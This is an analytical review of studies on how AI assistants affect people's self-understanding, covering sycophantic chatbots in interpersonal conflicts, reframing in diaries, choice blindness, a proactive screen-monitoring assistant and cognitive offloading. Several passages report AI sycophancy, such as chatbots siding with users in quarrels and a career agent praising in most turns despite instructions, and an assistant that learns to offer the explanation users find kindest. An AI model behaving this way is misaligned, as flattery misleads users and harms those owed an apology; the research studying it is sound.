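After the chat, people rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot averaged 1.04 points higher than those who used the critical one. The paper describes this as a 25% increase, which implies averages of roughly 5.2 and 4.2. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less willing to apologize, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behavior, scoring 0.49 points (about 10%) lower on the same kind of scale.

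When people rate how right they were in a quarrel, they are interpreting their own conduct, so a change in that rating is a change in self-understanding and not just in an opinion about the world. But the rating covers a single incident. The researchers didn't ask whether people now saw themselves as more reasonable in general, and an eight-turn chat is unlikely to have changed that much.

The direction of the change is also less certain than the paper suggests. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one made them doubt themselves, or some of each. We also don't know who was at fault in these 800 conflicts. If a woman said her brother had treated her badly and he had, the sycophantic chatbot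 may have been right to agree with her, and the critical one may have persuaded her to apologize when she had done nothing wrong.

Two further experiments partly address the second problem. The 1,605 participants imagined themselves in conflicts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is in the wrong. The researchers chose cases in which the voters had blamed the person asking. Each participant read one reply that either sided with them or agreed with the voters. The gap between the two groups in how right they felt was larger here, at 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been supported.

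The effect on real conflicts was only about half to two thirds as large as on imagined ones. People may be harder to influence about their own lives, because they remember what happened and may have been arguing their side for years. But the experiments with imagined conflicts also differed in that participants had no view before reading the scenario and the reply was a fixed text. A fair test would use the same chatbot for both kinds of conflict.

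In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, researchers also told half of the participants that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. Participants who were told it came from an AI trusted it less and thought its advice was worse, but it affected their judgment just as much. This is evidence against the idea that a label would protect users. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more affected, and many participants called the sycophantic replies "objective", "fair" or "honest".

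The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. The diarist's account of a loud restaurant similarly leaves out Ruth, and an assistant could have brought her back into the story by asking how she might have felt. People still rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly and were about 13% more willing to use it again, so a company that relies on user ratings could easily make the problem worse.

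### Relief and authorship

A user may simply want relief. Someone who can't sleep because she missed a deadline isn't necessarily trying to describe her week accurately, and a kinder version of events may help her sleep. She can use it as she would use music or a walk, without taking it as the truth about herself. People's first drafts also don't always deserve deference, because they can be wrong. If she writes "I ruin everything," the words are her own, but they are almost certainly false. Replacing them with a fair account of one bad week could improve her understanding of herself, and she might recognize this as soon as she reads it.

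Relief is a weaker justification for reframing when the new account will guide what someone does next. If the diarist accepts that she left the dinner to look after herself, she may feel better but never write to Ruth. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the user was comforted while the other person missed out on an apology. Yang and colleagues distinguish reframing from sycophancy because reframing challenges a user's negative thoughts, while a sycophantic AI would agree with them. That distinction holds for a man who thinks he is worthless, but if a man feels guilty because he behaved badly, challenging the negative thought could amount to flattering him.

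Noticing that a text isn't one's own probably offers some protection. Yang's participants noticed, and many corrected the AI's version. One crossed out part of a sentence because the AI had misread what they wrote, and others softened claims that sounded too sure. But in the sycophancy experiments, people who knew the advice came from an AI were no less affected by it. Knowing the source may do little by itself, and people may resist when the words clearly don't match their own views. A supportive reply to someone in a quarrel matches their views closely because it repeats their own case.

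Therapy usually needs people to make a new thought their own, so a reframing that always sounds like someone else's may do no lasting good. Editing may not preserve the protection either. Improving other people's ideas made Perfect and Stark's students more likely to claim them, and a participant who reworks the AI's account until it sounds right may eventually remember all of it as her own conclusion. Editing is still better than accepting the text unchanged, but it would be sensible to keep the original entry beside the edited version.

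An older field study suggests that people notice less in everyday use. In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) followed 24 people for 10 days as they kept a journal with a language model that helped them write. Many relied on the model too heavily, and they often put its emotional expressions ahead of their own. The format may explain the contrast with Yang's participants. A complete rewrite next to one's own draft invites comparison, while help with individual sentences may come before the writer has anything to compare it with. Yang and colleagues also asked their participants directly whether the text felt like theirs, a question few people ask themselves when they keep a diary.

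A person's account of herself can also change when every sentence in it is accurate and familiar to her. *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment on self-introductions mentioned earlier, in which the topics the model favored seemed to influence what people wrote about. Someone who introduces herself through her job because the assistant brought it up has written nothing false, and she would have no reason to feel that the text isn't hers. One introduction hardly matters, but if a diary assistant asked about work every evening, a year of entries could make work look like the center of her life.

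### An assistant that only asks questions

An assistant can leave interpretation to the user by asking questions. Early field studies of this approach were encouraging. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) built MindfulDiary, in which psychiatric patients kept a journal by talking with a language model. It helped patients write fuller daily records and helped clinicians understand their patients better. Cox and colleagues describe ExploreSelf, which generates questions as users write about a personal challenge. Its users reported deep engagement and insight. But most studies of this kind have no comparison group, so they can't show that an assistant's questions are better than a printed list.

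*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, prepared for a 2027 conference) analyzes conversations from a randomized trial of a four-day program in which young adults reflected on their careers. Some discussed their plans with an agent running GPT-4o, and the rest answered nearly the same questions on a form. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished.

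In the larger sample, people who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than those who had filled in the form. They also had a weaker sense of purpose in life, though all these differences were small, with standardized coefficients below 0.1. The people who had talked to the agent were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options, which could be good for somebody with an unsuitable plan. But the program was meant to help people commit to a path, and the form, which costs almost nothing to run, did this at least as well.

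To find out why, the researchers classified all 17,930 turns of the conversations, using language models they had first tested against two human coders. In the larger sample, the agent had instructions not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it praised people in about 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of the participants never received a challenge. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but the rate was so low that challenges were almost certainly rare.

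The praise had no detectable effect on how people felt or on their plans, even though some participants received three times as much of it as others. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because praise such as "Great, that clarity helps" doesn't tell people they were right in an argument with their sister. Everyone in the trial received some praise, so it had no comparison group without it.

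Pressure to decide did correlate with more doubt. The agent asked each person about ten times to settle on a goal, an obstacle or a next step. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrase, it asked whether the participant would rather seek advice or apply widely for jobs. The participant said both. The agent praised this answer, then asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant replied, "I guess reaching out first, maybe next week."

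The researchers counted 175 cases in which someone responded to the agent's request for a decision without making one. The agent almost always asked again, whereas a form would have accepted an answer such as "both". Just over half of these exchanges then produced a decision, but people worded these decisions less firmly than those they made at the first request or without being asked.

Participants who received more of these requests ended the study with more doubt, even after accounting for their initial doubt. A difference of one standard deviation in requests was associated with a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in doubt (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). This was the only one of 32 such tests to hold up. It involved 107 people, and the students in the first sample showed no clear effect. An undecided person would also attract more requests and have more doubts later.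 Nepal and colleagues therefore treat pressure as the best available explanation, not a proven cause.

People often sounded surer at the end of a session than at the beginning, but transcripts alone would have given a misleadingly good impression, because people don't always believe afterward what they say to a persistent questioner. Participants did use their own words, unlike the diary writers who had sentence suggestions. Of 6,491 replies, only two shared more than a fifth of their wording with the agent's preceding turns. When the researchers asked participants how the program had changed the way they thought about themselves, about two thirds described no change.

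### One reading, several readings or a question

Suppose the diarist writes, "I left the dinner early because I was envious of Ruth. I'm a terrible friend." An assistant could respond in at least three ways.

| Design | What the assistant might write | What it leaves to her | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | "I left early to look after myself, and that doesn't make me a bad friend." | Accepting, rejecting or editing it | She adopts it because it is kind and already sounds like her |
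| Several readings | "You could envy Ruth and still be glad for her. You could also owe her an apology. Or perhaps you were mostly worried about your own job." | Comparing them with what she remembers | All the readings lean the same way, or the right one is missing |
| A question | "What happened just before you wanted to leave?" | Finding the answer | The question assumes something, or the assistant keeps asking |

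None of these studies compared all three designs, so the case for one over another is partly theoretical. Offering a single reading requires the least effort from the user, which suits someone who is exhausted or struggles to find words. It also has the clearest evidence of a problem, because a single finished version made some of Yang's participants feel that the AI was speaking for them.

Offering several readings would make it clear that the matter is open, which is what the woman who asked for more options wanted. Yang and colleagues suggest letting users choose among versions with different degrees of optimism, but for the diarist, that could mean choosing between two cheerful accounts of looking after herself. A better set of readings would differ about what happened and include at least one she might not like.

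Questions leave the most to the user, but the career trial shows that they aren't always gentle. Asking "Were you overwhelmed?" has nearly the same effect as suggesting the word, and even a neutral question can feel like pressure the third time it is asked. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for a decision only once, treat "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking someone to choose. They also found that people said insightful things about themselves mostly on the first day, when the questions were about their past, and much less often when they were making plans. A diary assistant might therefore do better to ask what happened at the dinner than what the diarist intends to do about it, and to let her leave the entry unfinished if she doesn't yet know why she went home.

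## Experiments in which people are told what they want or feel

If a chatbot tells a diarist that she was overwhelmed and she agrees, an observer can't tell whether she recognized the feeling or just accepted the suggestion. Psychologists avoid this problem by telling people something false about themselves, for example that they chose a photograph they had actually turned down, and seeing whether they object. Because the statement is false, people who agree with it can't be recognizing a truth about themselves.

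### Reasons for choices people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the decision. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

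Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding the swaps they mentioned later brought the total to no more than 26%. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two women looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

People explained these false choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the photograph in their hand, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others still held part of their first preference and gave reasons that fitted only the original photograph, such as a smile when the woman in the new one was solemn.

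In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, a task that developers use to collect training data. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected answer on the next page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants did not object. One participant preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's name with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

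An assistant does something similar when it tells users what they said or chose earlier. But people who don't object don't necessarily believe what they're told. Nine participants described the trick in a questionnaire afterward, though they hadn't objected to any of the swaps. They may have been unsure, or may just have wanted to finish. People also notice more swaps when they have their own views on the subject. Wu cites research on moral and political attitudes in which participants detected between a third and a half of the swaps. A person might be even more likely to notice a change to her account of her own evening, but neither experiment tested that.

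### Does the false choice last?

Misleading people about what they chose can affect what they like afterward. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, mention earlier findings that people came to prefer the option swapped in for their original choice within seconds. Wu cites a study in which misleading people about which face they had chosen carried over into their later choices.

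The evidence on political decisions is mixed. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the two main coalitions. The researchers secretly altered the answers to favor the other side, then asked participants to explain them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and voting intentions shifted. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar study in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

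*Depolarizing American voters* deals more directly with self-understanding. False feedback about their survey answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. The researchers think participants inferred reasons for the answers they had apparently given, as self-perception theory would predict. The feedback was flattering, and the researchers suspect that people might have reacted differently if told they were "wishy-washy".

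Altered answers can also affect memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered some of people's answers to a questionnaire. When participants missed an alteration, their answers on a later memory questionnaire moved toward the false version 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of the answers that had not been altered. People probably missed alterations to answers they remembered poorly, which could explain part of the gap. But poor memory alone should produce changes in both directions, and only 2% of the answers with missed alterations changed in some other way.

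Whether people believe they made a choice themselves seems to matter. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which participants thought they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, though their choices were arbitrary. They came to like the "chosen" option more, but not when they believed a computer had chosen it.

If this applies to assistants, "I think crowds overwhelm you" may be safer than "As you told me in March, crowds overwhelm you", because the second presents the claim as the diarist's own. If the chatbot had suggested the idea in March and she had not objected, the second statement would be false in much the same way as Wu's heading. An assistant could reduce this risk by showing her exact words from March.

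### A sensor that names the feeling

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) tested feedback about people's emotions. A system measured electrical activity in the skin of 64 people, which changes with sweating. One version described its readings as showing how "alert and engaged" a person was, another as showing how "stressed" they were, and a third gave no description.

The descriptions significantly affected how participants thought they felt. Participants had ways to test the system's output but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

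Skin activity rises with both excitement and fear, so the sensor could detect arousal but not what it meant. That interpretation came from the label. The label wasn't necessarily wrong, since a person can be both alert and stressed, and on Taylor's account, coming to see a racing pulse as engagement might partly change the feeling itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a label can change how people report their emotions, but it doesn't show which participants ended up mistaken.

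The people most interested in such devices may be especially open to their interpretations. In a survey of 188 people that accompanied the experiment, many expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively. In the dissertation *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, Hollis (2018) adds that 63.3% of those who wanted an emotion tracker mainly hoped to understand themselves or to see how their emotions related to other things. People who wanted to track calories were more often pursuing a goal.

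Tracking doesn't always make people feel worse. In the dissertation's own 21-day field study, people who recorded their moods in an app did not differ significantly in well-being from people who only filled in surveys. By contrast, in a study the dissertation cites, people who received automatic feedback about their stress reported more of it than people who received none. One possible reason for the difference is that the app users entered their moods themselves rather than being told how they felt.

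### An AI that sees too much sadness

An assistant's influence may also build up over many small disagreements. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, though their participants judged strangers' faces rather than their own feelings. On each trial, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. "More sad" was correct on exactly half the trials.

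The researchers first trained an AI on the answers of 50 people, who had said "more sad" 53% of the time. The AI gave that answer 65% of the time. When training data are inconsistent, a model can raise its score by giving the more common answer more often. To test this explanation, they trained the same kind of model on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", and it labeled every set of faces sad. An assistant that guesses feelings from short, vague diary entries could guess the most common feeling too often for the same reason.

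A new group of participants then gave their own answers, saw the biased AI's answers, and could change their answers. They changed 32.72% of them when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. In a separate experiment with no partner, people changed 3.97% of their answers.

Participants also began to give different answers before seeing the AI's answer. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI, an average of 56.3% while working with it, and 61.44% in the last block of trials. People who worked with human partners showed no such drift. The drift was also smaller when participants believed that the AI was a person, so the reputation of AI probably added to its influence. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgment.

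Deferring was reasonable in this task because nobody can study 12 faces in half a second. People might resist more when the judgment is about their own evening. But Glickman and Sharot could measure the drift as an error because they knew the right answer for every set of faces. If a diarist gradually came to describe more of her evenings as overwhelming, nobody would have a correct answer to compare her descriptions with.

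### How a proactive assistant models its user

Some newer assistants infer what people want without waiting for a request. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, describe Coco, a desktop assistant that monitors the user's screen and decides when to offer help. It works as follows:

1. Coco takes screenshots, discards those that are nearly identical, and passes the rest to a model that can process images and text.
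2. The model writes a short note of what the user has been doing, a guess at the user's immediate goal, a reason for offering or withholding help, and a yes-or-no decision.
3. Coco stores all of this in its memory. Periodically, the same model looks for patterns in the stored outputs and writes general statements about the user, each linked to the outputs that support it.
4. When new screenshots arrive, the model receives them together with its most recent outputs and the most relevant general statements.
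5. If the decision is yes, a second program uses this background to prepare the help.
6. Coco then learns from the user's reaction. If the user rejects the help, the model writes a revised version of its output. If the user engages with it, Coco keeps the original output unchanged as a training example.

Coco also looks back for moments when it should have offered help, and counts its silence as a mistake if the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these moments are only possible opportunities to help, not confirmed user preferences.

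Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1. The score combined the share of its offers that people welcomed with the share of the moments when they wanted help that it detected. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six people received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six did later. In one researcher's copy, Coco first learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it had learned to stay silent when the researcher was only scrolling through the document.

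These gains may depend on the kind of help a person wants. In tests with simulated users, the same model and training method raised the score from 0.04 to 0.52 for a user who wanted as much automation as possible, but left it at about 0.39 for a user who was trying to learn and wanted help only when stuck.

A new assistant has no history to learn from, so it needs a starting guess. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people, then let it adapt to each real user's feedback. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. The first stage avoids collecting real people's data, but an unusual user has to correct assumptions the assistant learned from simulated people.

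### How a guess can confirm itself

Suppose Coco's model infers that a woman working late on a report wants to finish quickly. Coco offers her a draft, and she opens it. Because she opened it, the whole output becomes a training example, including the guess about her goal. But she may have opened the draft out of curiosity, or because she was tired that night and would normally prefer to write the report herself.

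The guess also enters Coco's memory before she responds. If the model later infers that she prefers to delegate her writing, its evidence will include its own earlier guesses. The next time she opens a blank document, the model will interpret the screen with that inference already in its input.

Acceptance is weak evidence when a person would have accepted the offer anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant tells the diarist she seems overwhelmed by crowds and offers to draft an apology to her host. She needs an apology either way, so she would accept 90% of the time if the guess were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong. If the guess starts with a 50% chance of being right, five acceptances should raise that to only about 64%. A calculation that wrongly used 30% instead of 80% would put it at 99.6%. Coco doesn't calculate probabilities this way, but any system that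 treats acceptance as agreement can make the same mistake.

Rejections can break the loop, since Coco revises its output when the user declines help. This works well for an unwanted draft, which people have an obvious reason to dismiss, but less well for a plausible remark about someone's motives, because people can let a false statement about themselves pass, as they did in Wu's experiment. If a system like Coco looked back for missed opportunities to help with a diary, it could also treat a long pause after "I felt" as a sign that the diarist was stuck, although the diarist may have been doing the thinking that the entry requires.

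Shao and colleagues did not test whether Coco's guesses about people's goals were correct, because their score measures only the timing of help. They warn that this kind of learning may reinforce undesirable patterns or mistake a passing habit for a lasting one, and they recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the system has learned. Developers could also test for the loop directly by sometimes offering the same help without the guess, or with a different one. If the diarist accepts the draft apology just as often when it gives a headache as the reason, her acceptance is not evidence that the guess about crowds was right.

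### When behavior predicts better than people do

There is also a good case for learning people's preferences from their behavior instead of asking them. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 imaginary work emails with the help of a language model. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which one in each pair they would rather have AI help with.

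Effort was the best predictor of participants' choices, with a correlation of 0.597 across the 16 emails, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. But when participants ranked the four factors afterward, urgency came first on average. They also mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end.

The researchers then tested three simple rules for predicting the 750 choices.

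| Basis of the rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people said mattered | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| What their choices suggested | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

So a designer who believed what people said would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it. But the best rule got only 27 more choices right than the rule based on people's statements, and was still wrong nearly four times in ten. Its weights also seem to come from the same choices it predicted, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

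Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a "complete preference inversion". On average, participants ranked urgency 2.06 and effort 2.18, which is almost a tie. Urgency could also have mattered in a way the average doesn't show. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, though this difference was not statistically significant. Participants who said that urgency mattered to them may therefore have been partly right.

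The study was about why people want help rather than whether they want it. Participants could say which email they wanted help with but were worse at explaining the choice, like the students who chose posters. The behavior measured was a choice between imaginary emails, so it doesn't show what help they would accept in their own inboxes.

Other research suggests that records can correct people's beliefs about themselves. Hollis's dissertation describes a study in which women's memories of their moods over the previous month matched their beliefs about menstruation, although their daily logs did not show the pattern they remembered. It also cites evidence that people judge themselves less accurately on traits where they want to look good, such as intelligence, than on traits such as extraversion. An outside record may therefore be most useful where people least want to be corrected. But the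 mood logs were the women's own daily reports, so they corrected the women's memories without overruling what the women had said they felt at the time.

### Is predicting a choice the same as knowing what someone wants?

A program could correctly predict every time that the diarist will leave a dinner with Ruth before ten o'clock, yet have no information about whether she leaves out of envy or tiredness. That may be enough for a calendar, but an assistant that offers to explain her behavior to her also needs information about her motives.

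People can also want something that their behavior doesn't yet reflect. A man who hopes to become a better writer may accept an AI draft of every difficult email because he is always short of time. A system that learns from what he accepts will offer him more drafts, and he will probably take them. Like Frankfurt's addict who hates his craving, he has a preference about his own preferences, and a record of the drafts he accepted doesn't show it.

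His statement isn't always the better guide, though. Some people who say they want to read more, call their parents or write their own emails mainly like the idea of being someone who does. If he has turned down every chance to practice for a year, an assistant that keeps taking his stated ambition at face value may be flattering him.

An assistant could show a user the record of his behavior instead of choosing between that behavior and what he says. Lai and colleagues recommend something like this, partly because learning from people's behavior without telling them risks manipulating their trust. The assistant might point out that he has accepted drafts for 11 of his last 12 long emails, whether or not they were urgent. He might reply that he evidently doesn't care much about writing them himself, in which case he has learned something from the record. Or he might ask the assistant to stop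 offering. The assistant would then have correctly predicted what he was going to do, but his first-person authority includes deciding what to do next.

Feelings are harder, because a decision the diarist makes now can't settle why she left the dinner. If the assistant learns only from the suggestions she accepts, it will learn which explanation she is most willing to hear. She may accept "overwhelmed" more readily than "envious" because it is kinder. The assistant will then offer "overwhelmed" more often, and if its success is measured by how often she accepts its suggestions, it will appear to understand her better.

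## Surveys and long-term studies of cognitive offloading

A diarist who lets an assistant explain her evenings for a year may end up with some wrong explanations, and she may also get worse at explaining her evenings herself. Most of the experiments on choices and feelings ended too soon to detect such a decline. Research on cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task, addresses it more directly.

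### Handing over a phone number or an interpretation

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give two everyday examples of offloading: tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. They argue that people offload partly because of what they believe about their own minds, and that these beliefs are often inaccurate. Someone who thinks she has a poor memory will write down things she would have remembered. Offloading usually makes a task easier but weakens people's memory of what they offloaded.

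Storing a phone number instead of memorizing it is a good trade, because the number is the same wherever it is stored and a wrong digit becomes obvious when someone dials it. Other errors can go unnoticed. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added items to information that people had stored outside their heads. People rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the added items as genuine.

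The diarist can check a phone number by dialing it, but she has no such test for an explanation of why she left the dinner, so she could believe a wrong one for years. Writing down a number also frees her to think about something else, but letting an assistant supply the explanation spares her from thinking about Ruth and the job, which, on Moran's account, nobody else can do for her.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, similarly distinguish offloading a discrete task, as with a calculator, from "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's judgment with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles, and most could consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower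 when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Trusting a chatbot that is usually right can be sensible, and people would also do badly with a dictionary that someone had tampered with. The extra confidence is more worrying, because it removes a reason to check.

A person who habitually offloads her thinking could lose her skill, her habit of trying first, or her sense that a thought is her own. She could lose one and keep another. An accountant who has used spreadsheets for twenty years may be slow at long division but have no doubt that the accounts are her work. A student may still write well but open the chatbot before she has tried.

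### What happens to skill when the AI is gone

The best evidence on skill comes from trials in which people work with AI, lose access to it, and then take a test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of these. In one, Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practiced with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students who never had AI.

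In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterward (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21). They also wrote better essays in a second session, when nobody had AI.

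The difference may come from what the AI replaced. Students in the second trial had a fixed amount of time, and those with AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading and searching. In mathematics, students do much of their learning by solving practice problems, so a chatbot that solves the problems for them takes that learning away. Contractor and Reyes also found that students who mainly had AI write for them submitted better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later. These students made up 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and had chosen to work that way.

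Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers could presumably judge the drafts and learn from them. The difference between the two groups resembles that between Agnes the editor and Agnes at nine.

Long-term evidence is less encouraging. Fan reports a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. According to PPC Land (2026), Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and found that AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. They compared how students' scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed among students who had not yet started. The Decoder explains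 that this method assumes both groups' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that students reported their own starting dates. If some students turned to AI because they had begun to struggle, the results would make AI look worse than it is.

A loss of skill may also stay hidden as long as the AI is available. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions on a mathematics learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, scores for retained knowledge fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Nobody tests someone who writes a diary with an AI on how well she writes without it, so she would have few chances to notice that she had become worse at explaining herself.

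Experienced professionals can lose skill as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills, including problem solving. It treats AI's effect on skills as an open question, which seems right because AI, unlike a calculator, can also decide which calculation to do.

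Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is probably the best-known study in this area, but it is weak evidence. The researchers used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT over several sessions. Only 18 took part in the last session, in which some people who had used ChatGPT had to write without it. Their brain activity did not fully return to the pattern of people who had written unaided, and the researchers concluded that prolonged use may impair engagement and learning. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), a critical reply, argues that the sample is too small for the number of comparisons. It also criticizes the EEG analysis and notes that the original paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately from its essays.

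### Giving up sooner

A person can keep a skill and still stop using it when a task gets hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this by letting people skip problems. They recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. They gave some participants a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the answers, then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

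| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak students with AI could pass this check by asking for the answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

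In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The experiment can't establish that asking for hints protects people, because the groups may already have differed. People who had AI and ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it, although both groups had worked unaided. The people who ignored it must have differed in some way, perhaps in interest, that three easy fraction problems at the start did not reveal.

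People could also skip problems without losing pay, and the test came immediately after the AI disappeared, so some may just have been annoyed. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, the same problem feels like more work. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone. On Risko and Gilbert's account, people who underestimate their own ability offload more, so offloading could lead to more offloading.

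### Worrying that the work isn't one's own

In *Is It Mine or Not Mine?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 trainee teachers in eastern China, 93% of them women. They mainly studied how much the trainees worried that lesson plans made with AI were not really theirs, and that they were losing the ability to plan lessons alone.

Su and colleagues defined dependence on AI as turning to it by default, finding it hard to work without it, and accepting its output uncritically. Students one standard deviation higher in dependence tended to be about half a standard deviation more worried (standardized coefficient 0.47), after controlling for their anxiety about AI and their impulsivity. How often students used AI did not explain this link.

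Someone who says she finds it hard to work without AI will naturally also worry that her ability is declining, so some of the link may come from overlap between the questions. The students answered all the questions at one time, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that a model with cause and effect reversed would fit their data equally well.

They also measured worry about losing ownership rather than actual loss. People in the memory experiment who confidently claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own would have seen no reason to worry. A student who suspects that her lesson plan is mostly the AI's work may be judging her contribution accurately, and she is in a better position to do something about it.

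### Dependent and autonomous offloading

Whether offloading weakens thought may depend on how people use the help. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In *dependent* offloading, a person lets AI do the core thinking and agrees with statements such as "I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly". In *autonomous* offloading, the person uses AI's suggestions as a starting point and compares them with their own reasoning.

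The researchers surveyed 589 people in China, 516 of them students and 73 early in their careers, three times at two-week intervals. The first survey asked how people used AI, and the last asked them to rate their own thinking. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of answers.

| Self-rating four weeks later | Dependent offloading | Autonomous offloading |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do similar tasks without AI | −0.23 | +0.20 |
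| Creativity | −0.13 | +0.21 |
| Thinking information through | −0.16 | +0.28 |
| Independent judgment | −0.30 | +0.14 |

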